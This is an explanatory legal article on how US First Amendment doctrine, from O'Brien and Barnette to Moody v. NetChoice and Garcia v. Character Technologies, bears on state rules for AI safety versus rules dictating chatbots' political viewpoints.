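# Free-speech law and the line between regulating AI safety and regulating AI viewpoints

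## How US free-speech law sorts rules about AI

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Its text names only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends it to state and local governments. It does not bind private companies, so a developer can train its chatbot to favour one political party without violating the Constitution, but a state that ordered the developer to do so very likely would violate it. American governments have begun to regulate AI, which raises the question of whether they can have the power to require safeguards against catastrophic harm from AI models without also having power over the political outlook of the models' outputs.

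The power to regulate AI safety and the power to regulate AI viewpoints are hard to separate because both act on the same methods of shaping a model. Developers shape a language model largely by training it on examples and on ratings of its answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. They also add written instructions that the model receives before the user's question. These methods teach a model to refuse help with a nerve agent, and they also determine whether it calls a group of people "undocumented" or "illegal". Some safeguards, such as filters that scan requests, are outside the model, but much of what people call safety and much of what they call bias come from the same process. If the law defined safety loosely enough, an agency with the power to order safety changes to that process could end up ordering changes to the model's politics as well.

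Courts have no special free-speech test for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) treats most of the field as a matter of applying established principles in a new setting, and thinks it essential to distinguish rules based on viewpoint, rules based on content and rules based on neither. A court reviewing a new AI law would ask roughly five questions: whether the First Amendment applies to the activity; whether the rule targets conduct, a subject or an opinion; whether it restricts speech or compels it; whether the speech is commercial; and whether the government is regulating, buying something or speaking for itself. The answers determine which test the law must pass, and the choice of test often decides the case.

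### Whether the First Amendment applies

Lawyers call this first question "coverage". A law that regulates conduct without regulating speech may face only rational-basis review, which it survives if it is a rational way to address a problem. The Congressional Research Service describes this route in *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* and adds that the Supreme Court has not often used it to uphold a law against a First Amendment challenge.

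US free-speech law covers many kinds of expression, but in the draft-card case described below, the Supreme Court refused to accept that any conduct becomes "speech" whenever the person doing it means to express an idea. In *Hurley v. Irish–American Gay Group of Boston* (1995), the Court treated a parade as speech although its organisers had written none of the banners and had no single message. It noted that requiring a clear message would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. The Court has also held that creating and disseminating information is speech.

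Whether a model's output counts as protected speech is disputed. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that it does not, because protected speech needs a protected speaker and an AI output is not a communication from one. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, argues that the First Amendment protects speech made with AI just as it protects speech made without it. The two positions partly overlap, since Salib accepts that the First Amendment still applies, less stringently, when the government regulates the tools that people use to speak and listen, as it might regulate loudspeakers. Sunstein likewise argues that a restriction on AI can raise serious problems if it affects human speakers or readers, whether or not the AI itself has rights.

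Some speech, such as fraud, defamation and speech integral to a crime, loses protection because of what it does. FIRE itself accepts that states may punish such speech when someone uses AI to produce it.

### Conduct, subject or opinion

A law can restrict speech without being about speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien*, from 1968. David O'Brien burned his draft registration certificate as a protest against the Vietnam War, and the government convicted him under a 1965 amendment that made it a crime to destroy such certificates knowingly. The justices were willing to assume that the burning had enough of a message in it to bring in the First Amendment. They upheld the conviction anyway and set out a test for laws that burden speech only incidentally. The government must show that

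- it has the constitutional power to make the rule;
- the rule furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression;
- the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

This is a form of intermediate scrutiny. Later decisions have softened the last requirement, so that a rule meets it if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

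The third requirement matters most. The government wanted draft certificates kept intact because they proved registration, showed the address of the local board and carried a reminder to report a change of address. Burning one did the same damage whether the owner did it at a rally or alone in a kitchen. The Supreme Court contrasted this with an earlier case, *Stromberg v. California*, in which the state had punished people for displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government. In that case, the harm the state saw came from the message. The comparable question for any AI rule is whether the harm would still occur if nobody understood or cared what the output meant.

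A law does not pass this test just because a state calls it a regulation of commerce. Vermont made that argument in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies' sales representatives used the records to tailor their pitches. Vermont banned the sale of the records, and their use for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Researchers could still have them, and so could people engaged in certain "educational communications". The state argued that it was merely regulating a commodity, which is how a federal appeals court had treated similar records. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three.

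The Supreme Court accepted that a law directed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. A ban on race-based hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and an ordinance against outdoor fires can stop someone burning a flag. But Vermont's law singled out marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and drug companies as speakers. The legislature's own findings said that the companies' marketing was often in conflict with the state's goals. The Court compared the law to one forbidding trade magazines to buy ink, and held that this was enough for heightened scrutiny even if the records were only a commodity. By the same reasoning, a limit on computing power or training data that applied to every AI developer would look like the law in *O'Brien*, while one that applied only to developers of "biased" chatbots would look like the ban on buying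 ink.

The two cases are slightly in tension about how to treat legislative motive. In *O'Brien* the justices refused to strike down an otherwise valid statute over what a few members of Congress had said about it. In *Sorrell* they relied on the legislature's formal findings as evidence of whom the law was aimed at. So complaints about the politics of chatbots could do a statute great harm if they appear in its preamble, but may do little if they appear only in a sponsor's stray speech.

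A rule that regulates speech based on its subject is content-based, and courts presume it invalid. An example would be a rule covering all chatbot answers about elections. If the rule punished only answers that favoured one candidate, it would also be viewpoint-based, which is even harder for the government to defend. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, and few laws survive it. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest, meaning that no less restrictive rule would achieve it.

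### Speech the government forces

The rules discussed so far stop or burden speech, but a state can also require it. The main authority against that is *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). In 1942 West Virginia's board of education made the flag salute compulsory in public schools. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they regard the flag as an image that the Bible forbids them to bow to. Their children faced expulsion, and the parents faced fines of up to $50 and up to thirty days in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, overruling a decision it had made three years earlier. In the opinion's best-known sentence, the majority wrote that no official can prescribe "what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion".

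Two other parts of the opinion bear on AI. Justice Jackson, writing for the majority, thought forcing a person to affirm a belief would need "even more immediate and urgent grounds" than forcing them to keep quiet. He also left the government free to promote national unity by persuasion and example, but not by compulsion.

*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the principle from reciting a creed to displaying one. New Hampshire stamped its motto, "Live Free or Die", on the licence plates of private cars. George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, covered it up, and the state prosecuted him three times in five weeks and jailed him for fifteen days. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not turn his car into a "mobile billboard" for its ideology. It considered whether either of the state's two interests was sufficiently compelling. The first was helping police to recognise passenger cars.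 The justices replied that the pattern of letters and numbers already did that, and that a state must consider less drastic means. The second was fostering state pride and an appreciation of history. The justices held that this interest was not ideologically neutral and could not outweigh Maynard's right to refuse to display the state's message.

Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that the state had not made Maynard affirm anything, because nobody who sees a licence plate thinks the driver wrote it. His objection applies well to chatbots, since one could also doubt that anybody reads a chatbot's answer on tax policy as the sincere belief of the company that sells it. But the majority's rule applies even if nobody attributes the message to the person spreading it, because the rule protects people from having to spread a message as well as from having to profess it.

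*Hurley* applies the principle in the setting closest to AI, because the speaker there selected other people's messages. A private council ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade and turned away a group that wanted to march behind a banner identifying it as Irish American, gay, lesbian and bisexual. Massachusetts courts ordered the council to admit the group under a law against discrimination in public accommodations, such as inns and places of amusement. The Supreme Court accepted the law as it applied to inns, but held that applying it to the parade made the organisers change their own message.

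An AI developer would want to cite several points in the opinion. Business corporations, as well as individuals and the press, have the right to choose what to leave out of their speech. That right covers facts the speaker would rather avoid as well as opinions. The justices also considered a broader defence of the order, that it might help produce a society whose speakers were free of bias, or at least neutral towards the groups the law protected, and they called that aim "a decidedly fatal objective".

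A state would respond by citing *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, an older case in which the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a rule requiring cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. In *Hurley*, the Court distinguished *Turner* on the grounds that viewers did not take a broadcast channel for the cable company's own opinion and that the company controlled a physical line through which it could shut out other speakers. Whether a chatbot is more like the parade in *Hurley* or the cable system in *Turner* is unsettled, and depends partly on how far the law protects technology companies' editorial choices, the subject of *Moody v. NetChoice*.

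### Commercial speech

Selling an AI model does not make all of its output commercial speech, just as selling a newspaper does not make its columns advertisements. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court described commercial speech both as speech that proposes a commercial transaction and as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. An advertisement for a chatbot fits both descriptions, but a chatbot's answer to a question about border policy fits neither very well, even if the user pays a monthly fee.

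The case arose after New York, during an energy shortage, ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The state kept the ban after the shortage had eased. The justices set out four steps, now called the *Central Hudson* test. First, the speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading, or it has no protection. If it meets that requirement, the government must have a substantial interest, the rule must directly advance that interest, and the rule must not be more extensive than necessary. New York's interest in saving energy was substantial, but its ban failed the last step because it stopped utilities from promoting even services that would not have increased total energy use.

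The Supreme Court also refused to let companies avoid this test by linking a product to a public controversy. A utility's direct comments on energy policy have full protection, but the test still applies to an advertisement that mentions the environment. By the same reasoning, "our model is the least biased on the market" is a sales claim, and a state can punish it if it is misleading.

Courts review required disclosures in advertising less strictly. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that those who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him partly for this omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Court reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest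 in withholding accurate information about its own services.

Under *Zauderer* review, the required statement must consist of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which the service is available. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing consumer deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state does not have to show that it chose the least restrictive method or addressed the whole problem at once. Where the risk of deception is obvious, it does not need a survey to prove that customers would be misled. For these reasons, *Zauderer* is the test a state most wants courts to apply to a disclosure law. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies, especially since the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a disclosure on a controversial subject in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018).

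### Regulator, buyer or speaker

These tests apply when the government tells private parties what to do. The government may also express its own views. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the designs on Texas's specialty licence plates are the state's own speech, so Texas could reject a plate with a Confederate flag. But *Wooley* remains good law, so a state still cannot make a driver display a message the driver objects to.

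A government also has more freedom to set terms when it buys a service than when it regulates one, because a customer can specify what it wants. Free-speech problems arise when it uses its purchases to control what the supplier tells everyone else.

### One statute, three clauses

Suppose a state passes an "AI Responsibility Act" for developers of the largest models. It has three clauses.

1. Developers must keep their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in secure storage with access limited to named staff.
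2. Developers must publish a plan that describes how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone to cause mass deaths.
3. Models must give politically neutral answers to questions about immigration.

A legislature could describe all of these as AI safety. A court would ignore the label and take the clauses one at a time.

The storage clause looks like a security rule. It applies regardless of what a model's outputs say, and a stolen copy is dangerous because of what the thief can do with it. A court could well treat the clause as a regulation of conduct and ask only whether it is rational. The developer's best reply is that weights are information, and that the Supreme Court described the dissemination of information as speech in *Sorrell*. That reply has some force for a company that wants to publish its weights, since the clause would stop it,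 but it is weak for a company that never planned to release them. Even if the First Amendment applies, a court would probably review the clause under *O'Brien*. The state would then have to show a substantial interest in preventing theft and misuse, unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a restriction no broader than that interest needs. A ban on all publication would be harder to defend on the last point than a duty to encrypt. If the legislature confined the clause to models with "extremist" opinions, the case would resemble *Sorrell* and the state would probably lose.

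The plan clause forces a company to speak, so *O'Brien* no longer fits. The state would ask the court to apply *Zauderer*, which fits imperfectly because the rule in that case protected customers from a misleading promise in an advertisement, while a safety plan is mainly meant to protect bystanders from a disaster. Much also depends on what the plan must contain. Whether and when a company ran a particular test is a fact, but experts differ on how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon. A duty to publish that judgement in the state's own terms would be much easier to attack.

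If *Zauderer* does not apply, a court might use *Central Hudson* because the plan concerns a commercial product. Or it might apply strict scrutiny, following *Hurley*, under which even compelled statements of fact can violate the speaker's rights. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is clearly compelling, but it would have trouble showing that the clause is narrowly tailored, because the company would argue that it could file the plan confidentially with a regulator instead of publishing it. Of the three clauses, this one's outcome is the hardest to predict. *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), a guide for policymakers, calls the precedents in this area "rapidly developing and often contradictory". *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state disclosure mandates for AI firms may violate the First Amendment.

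The neutrality clause is the hardest to defend. It applies to answers about a particular subject, immigration, so it is content-based on its face. It also compels political speech, so neither of the commercial-speech tests is available. To enforce it, an official has to decide which answers are neutral, for example by choosing between "undocumented" and "illegal", or ruling on whether an answer about wages must mention the economists who find that immigration lowers them. The clause may therefore favour nobody on paper, as the state would argue, but stop being viewpoint-neutral the first time anyone enforces it. *Barnette* forbids officials to decide what is orthodox in politics, and *Hurley* rejects using the law to make a private speaker neutral. A state could argue that a handful of companies now answer questions for a very large public, much as cable operators once controlled a line into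 the home. *Hurley* makes that argument difficult too, because the parade's size and success did not by themselves give the state a right to alter it.

The state's strongest argument would be Salib's, that the First Amendment doesn't cover a chatbot's answers because there is no protected speaker behind them. Even if a court agreed, the clause would still regulate, by subject, a tool that people use to read and write about politics. That is close to the ban on ink that troubled the justices in *Sorrell*. The state would do better to limit the clause to chatbots that its agencies buy for their own use. It would then be acting as a customer, and the developer's objection would be much weaker, unless the contract also dictated the answers that the developer's other users receive.

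## Moody v. NetChoice and the protection of editorial choices

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to change how large social-media companies treat their users' posts. Florida's legislature found that platforms had "unfairly censored" Floridians, and the governor of Texas said the companies were encouraging a "dangerous movement" to silence conservatives. Lawsuits against both laws reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The majority rejected the Texas law's aim in broad terms, and a law requiring politically balanced AI outputs would share that aim.

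### The Texas and Florida laws

Texas's law covered social-media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It forbade them to "censor" a post because of its viewpoint, which meant removing the post, stopping it from earning money, showing it to fewer people or otherwise discriminating against it. The law made exceptions for some content, such as direct incitement to crime. A platform could still ban a whole subject. The state's solicitor general told the justices that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove the posts in favour of Al-Qaeda and keep the ones against it.

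Florida's law covered more companies than Texas's, possibly including Gmail and Uber. It barred platforms from acting against a news organisation because of what the organisation published, and from demoting posts by or about political candidates. It also required platforms to apply their own rules consistently. Users could sue for up to $100,000 per violation. Both laws required platforms to explain to users why they had removed a post.

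NetChoice, a trade association whose members include the owners of Facebook and YouTube, sued in both states with a second association, and trial courts blocked both laws. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that the First Amendment protects moderation as a form of editorial judgement, and left most of the block in place. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that moderation is "not speech" and added that even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

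### What the Supreme Court decided

The formal result was narrow. All nine justices agreed to set aside both appeals-court decisions and send the cases back, because the lower courts had not considered the full range of the laws' applications. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which claim that a law is invalid in general and not just as applied to one company. To win one under the First Amendment, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also governed direct messages, Gmail's filtering, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo.

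The U.S. Supreme Court told the lower courts to determine everything each law covers, decide which applications are constitutional, and weigh those against the unconstitutional ones. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court to gather the facts. An AI company that challenged a whole statute would also have to account for everything it covers, which might include spam filters and fraud detectors as well as chatbots if the statute defined "AI system" broadly. Justice Barrett advised NetChoice's members to challenge the laws as applied to particular features rather than as a whole.

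Justice Kagan's majority opinion also explained how the First Amendment applies to the Texas law, so that the Fifth Circuit would not repeat its mistakes. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the opinion in full. Justice Jackson joined the review of precedents but thought it too early to apply them to the Texas law. Justice Alito, writing for himself and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called everything beyond the formal result nonbinding. His view has some force, since the justices set the judgments aside for a different reason, but a lower court that ignored the rest of the opinion would be disregarding five justices' explanation of the law.

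### Curating other people's speech

The majority started from *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that had attacked them, because the law interfered with editors' choice of what to print. In a 1986 case, the Court ruled that California could not make an energy company put a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes. From these cases and *Hurley*, the majority drew the rule that ordering someone to carry other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem if and only if the order would alter the carrier's own expression. A shopping mall that had to admit people with leaflets was not engaged in its own expression, and neither were law schools that had to admit military recruiters.

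The majority thought that the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube resembled the newspaper. Both companies publish standards listing the messages they disfavour and write algorithms to enforce them. In a single quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed. The majority thought the companies could carry most of what users post and still be protected, as the Boston parade organisers were after letting in almost everyone. It also rejected the argument that nobody mistakes a stranger's post for Facebook's own opinion, because the Court has never made a compiler's protection depend on the risk of that mistake. For companies that compile speech, this answers Justice Rehnquist's objection in *Wooley*.

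### Why a state may not legislate for balance

The U.S. Supreme Court majority did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny because the Texas law would fail either way. Even intermediate scrutiny, the easier test, requires under *O'Brien* that the state's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression, and Texas had always said that it wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms. The majority said that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The government can try to widen the range of views people hear by other means, such as enforcing competition law.

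Texas relied on *Turner*, the cable case. The majority replied that the government's purpose in *Turner* was to preserve local television stations for households without cable, a purpose unrelated to what the stations broadcast. Texas also described its law as a ban on "viewpoint discrimination". The majority pointed out that courts use that phrase for something governments may not do, whereas Texas was using it to stop private companies from deciding which views to convey.

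Under *Moody*, a state could not require chatbots to give equal weight to both sides of the abortion debate because it dislikes the present mix of answers. Arguing that the rule favours neither side, and so deserves only intermediate scrutiny, would not save it. The legislature might offer a different reason, such as protecting customers who bought a chatbot advertised as neutral. That would justify punishing false advertising, but it would be a poor justification for dictating the answers.

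A law against catastrophic risk is easier to defend because its purpose is to prevent mass deaths, not to rebalance a debate. The majority also said its opinion left states free to regulate the platforms on "a whole array of subjects". But a safety rule could still be invalid. A ban on outputs that explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, would restrict text because of its content, and a court would have to decide whether the state had drawn the ban narrowly enough.

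All of this assumes that a developer expresses something through its model's outputs. If it does not, the state has much less to justify.

### What the opinions left open

The majority's main reservation, made in a footnote, was that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users act online, "without any regard to independent content standards". Facebook and YouTube do have written standards, which count against a post no matter who is looking at it.

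Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* considers three ways a platform might use algorithms to select or remove posts. In the first, people at the platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and they build an algorithm to find and delete them. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects that choice even if no person reviews most of the deletions. In the second, the algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, and she thought the answer might be different. In the third, the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, and the tool uses a large language model to determine what is hateful. She left open whether any human being has made an expressive choice in that case. She thought technology may weaken the connection between what a platform removes and what any person believes.

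She also noted that foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a platform might lose protection if executives in another country decide which views it spreads. The same question would arise for a chatbot whose developer is in China.

Justice Alito's doubts were more general. He would protect a compilation only if the compiler selects the content, uses the whole to make some collective point, and can show that the content it is forced to include affects its own message. A general-purpose chatbot might have trouble meeting the second requirement, because its recipes, tax answers and sonnets make no obvious collective point. Alito calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data in a day as one issue of the *New York Times* contains, and doubted that anyone could find a shared message in so much material. He also observed that platforms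 increasingly moderate with AI, whose decisions even its programmers do not really understand, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. Justice Thomas wanted the lower courts to consider treating platforms as common carriers, like railways or telephone companies, which must serve everyone.

Four of the nine justices have written or joined an opinion that questions whether the First Amendment protects decisions made by AI, though none of them has answered the question. One of the four, Barrett, was also the fifth vote for the majority's analysis of the Texas law.

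### Recommendation feeds in California

California's SB 976, a law on children's use of social media, has since tested the majority's footnote. It bars platforms from giving minors a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, unless a parent consents. Even with consent, the default limit is one hour a day. Platforms can still remove content that breaks their rules.

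NetChoice brought a facial challenge, and in 2024 a federal trial court in San Jose declined to block the feed rules. The Ninth Circuit mostly affirmed. Nelson (2025), writing for the appeals court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences back to them. Placing a company on that spectrum requires facts about that company's algorithm, so Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately.

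On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila denied the companies' motions for a preliminary injunction. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) divided each company's system into two stages. In the first, the company removes or demotes posts that break its written standards. In the second, it ranks the remaining posts by predicting, for instance, how likely a user is to like a video, comment on it or watch it to the end. Davila accepted that the first stage is expressive because it carries a "moral valence". A company that removes hate speech, for example, is saying that hate speech is bad. He found that the companies had not shown that the second stage is also expressive.

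The companies argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the user's own data determines what "this" is, so a feed full of cat videos does not reflect any executive's opinion of cats. The companies also pointed out that their employees design the systems and choose what the systems should maximise, but Davila did not think this human involvement could give a feed a message it otherwise lacked.

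The ruling concerns recommendations based on data about the user, and Davila noted that further evidence could still show the provisions to be unconstitutional. It is narrower than the summary in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a critical article from the technology news site, which says that blocking speech is protected but recommending it isn't. An editor's list of the day's ten best videos would also be a recommendation, and nothing in Davila's reasoning would deny it protection.

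The criticism in Mike Masnick's Techdirt article has more force. He objects that the *Moody* majority only postponed the question of recommendation feeds, and that Barrett raised it without exploring an answer. Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, sees the order as a blow both to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila also borrowed heavily from Alito's concurrence, including its description of some platforms as "dumb pipes", although only three justices signed it. And the *Moody* majority knew that Facebook and YouTube rank posts mostly by users' interests and past activity, yet still treated the main feeds as the companies' own expression. Davila's answer, that some moderation does not make the whole feed expressive, is a possible but not obvious reading of the footnote.

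The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Later in August, Davila declined to block the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

The ruling may also affect who is liable for harmful content. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers had tended to assume that if a platform lost this shield because a feature was its own work, it would at least gain First Amendment protection for that feature. According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the San Jose order puts this assumption in doubt, so a platform could end up with neither defence.

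### From moderating posts to training a model

Developers and their allies want to extend *Moody* to AI. The simplest version of the argument, in Corbin Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), is that AI firms decide what a model will and won't say when they select training data, set goals for its behavior and build filters. He adds that the Supreme Court has already protected such decisions by newspapers, parade organizers and platforms. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has used *Moody* similarly against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems.

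A chatbot developer is like a platform in that both decide in advance what kinds of content they do not want, and software then applies the decision far more often than people could. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a platform chooses among posts that people have written, while a chatbot writes new text. The platform's feed certainly contains speech, and the only dispute is whether the arrangement is speech as well. If a chatbot's text is the developer's speech, the developer is more like an author than an editor and might deserve more protection than Facebook. If it isn't, there may be no human speaker at all, which is the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

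How strong the analogy is also depends on which method of shaping the model a law interferes with. The opinions in *Moody* do not discuss model training, so the analogy has to rest on their reasoning.

Written behaviour guidelines are the closest match to the platforms' content rules. Some developers write long documents on how a model should behave, including on contested political subjects. These resemble Facebook's Community Standards because people wrote them, they express judgements about what is appropriate, and they apply to every user. But they help a developer only as far as the model follows them. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the platforms' judgements show up in their feeds, so a state would try to prove that a model's answers have little to do with its guidelines.

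System prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, have a strong case for protection if they are specific. "Do not endorse candidates for office" is close to Barrett's first example, in which people make the decision and software carries it out. "Be fair" is closer to her third, because the model has to work out what fairness means. A law that dictated a system prompt's wording would raise a further problem, because the prompt is itself a text that a person wrote.

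Training a model on human feedback could count as a protected editorial choice or not, depending on whose judgement the feedback reflects. If a company pays people to rate answers according to its guidelines, the ratings reflect the company's judgement, though less exactly than a written rule would. If it trains the model on which answers ordinary users prefer, it is acting much like the platforms in the San Jose case, because it has decided to give users what they like and let them determine what that is. On Davila's reasoning, a state could more easily regulate how a chatbot is tuned to keep people talking than its rules about hate speech.

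Unplanned behaviour is the hardest to defend as an editorial choice. If a model leans left on taxation because of patterns in its training data, and nobody at the company intended this or knew about it, it is hard to identify a human decision for the First Amendment to protect. The developer would have a better argument once it had noticed the lean and decided to leave it alone. It could also argue that, even if the lean was accidental, an order to make the model "balanced" would force it to build the government's idea of balance into its product and distribute it. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because under *Moody* the state's motive becomes a problem only if the developer is already engaged in expression.

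Oddly, a company with detailed political rules for its chatbot would then have more protection than one that tried to have none. This would give developers worried about state regulation a reason to write their opinions into their chatbots' rules.

### The "speech certainty" objection

If *Speech Certainty* (Mackenzie Austin and Levy 2025) is right, none of these distinctions matters. The paper argues that something is a person's speech only if that person knows for certain what they have said at the moment they say it. Until recently nobody needed to state this rule, because all speech satisfied it, but the paper argues that machine-learning output does not.

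Austin and Levy explain the idea with imaginary social networks. On PlumsUp, users may post only pictures of plums. The programmer writes a rule by hand that accepts any image that is at least 70% purple. The rule identifies plums with 78% accuracy and sometimes lets in an aubergine. Austin and Levy say the feed is still her speech, because the software does exactly what she wrote. A rival network, PlumGPT, uses a trained model that is right 88% of the time. The model's rules came from gradient descent, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly adjusted the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The programmer did not write these rules and cannot fully explain them. Because she can't know when or why the model will let in a peach, Austin and Levy conclude that the feed is not her speech.

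Austin and Levy anticipate several ways around this. They argue that published guidelines do not help, because explaining an action does not turn it into speech. Nor can users claim a right to receive the output, any more than hikers have a First Amendment right to hear the wind in the trees. Austin and Levy do accept that when a person later steps in to remove a particular post, that decision is speech. They also accept the main consequence of their argument, that governments would be free to regulate much of what social-media platforms, search engines and AI companies do. The immigration-neutrality clause in the imaginary AI Responsibility Act would then raise no First Amendment problem in how it applies to the model's outputs. Salib reaches the same conclusion about AI outputs on different grounds.

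Barrett's concurrence is hard to reconcile with this theory. Her first example protects people who decide to remove posts about a candidate and use an algorithm to delete them, and she did not ask whether they wrote its rules by hand or trained it. She was worried about a company that lets AI decide what counts as hateful. A company that decided this for itself and used a trained model to find the matching posts would seem to be protected under her approach, even though the model would make unpredictable mistakes. Austin and Levy can correctly reply that the majority relied on an undeveloped record, and that better evidence about how the algorithms work could change the result. Alito's opinion gives them some support.

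The theory also has an internal difficulty. Austin and Levy say that output from hand-written code is still speech when it has unexpected bugs, because the machine is still executing what the programmer wrote. But a programmer with a bug in her code does not know what she is publishing. They seem to care about who wrote the rule much more than whether that person knew what it would produce. If so, it's less clear why a developer has said nothing when she writes "do not endorse candidates" in a system prompt and the model nearly always follows the instruction. The plum example has a similar problem, because the theory denies protection to the network whose feed more closely matches its owner's wishes.

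Other scholars reject this conclusion. Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam argue that the First Amendment does cover AI algorithms that craft content, according to *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, Vanderbilt Law School's summary of their work. Barthold emphasizes readers, whose right to receive ideas does not, in his view, depend on liking AI companies or granting them rights. He warns that if outputs have no protection, a state could order a chatbot to avoid the subject of slavery or refuse questions that embarrass people in power. Austin and Levy's theory offers no obvious First Amendment basis for ruling that out. This makes a court less likely to adopt their account of speech in full, though it doesn't show that the account is wrong. A court could instead follow Barrett and ask how much of the decision a human made.

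## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether chatbot output is speech

*Moody* concerned companies that arrange other people's posts. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit in Florida, raised the question of whether text that a chatbot composes is speech. The parties settled before any court gave a final answer.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users message "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it within a couple of months, grew withdrawn, quit his basketball team and believed he had fallen in love with a Character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after he and the Character last exchanged messages. Later that year Garcia sued the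 developer, Character Technologies, in federal court in Orlando. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had once employed the founders and supplied the company with computing power. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss every claim on free-speech grounds. *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes two of the company's arguments. The company argued that courts have regularly dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that Garcia wanted a court order changing how the chatbot worked, which would violate users' right to receive its output. Courts have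 in fact refused, for example, to apply strict product liability to the contents of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books, but those works were written by people.

### What the judge decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. A judge at this stage assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Conway did not find that the app had caused Sewell's death.

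Conway first ruled in the company's favour that it could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Parties normally cannot assert other people's rights, but courts sometimes let sellers assert those of their customers. The Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law that allowed young women to buy weak beer at an earlier age than young men, although the vendor's own rights were not at stake. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. The result was slightly odd, because the company was asserting its users' rights against a claim brought on behalf of one of them.

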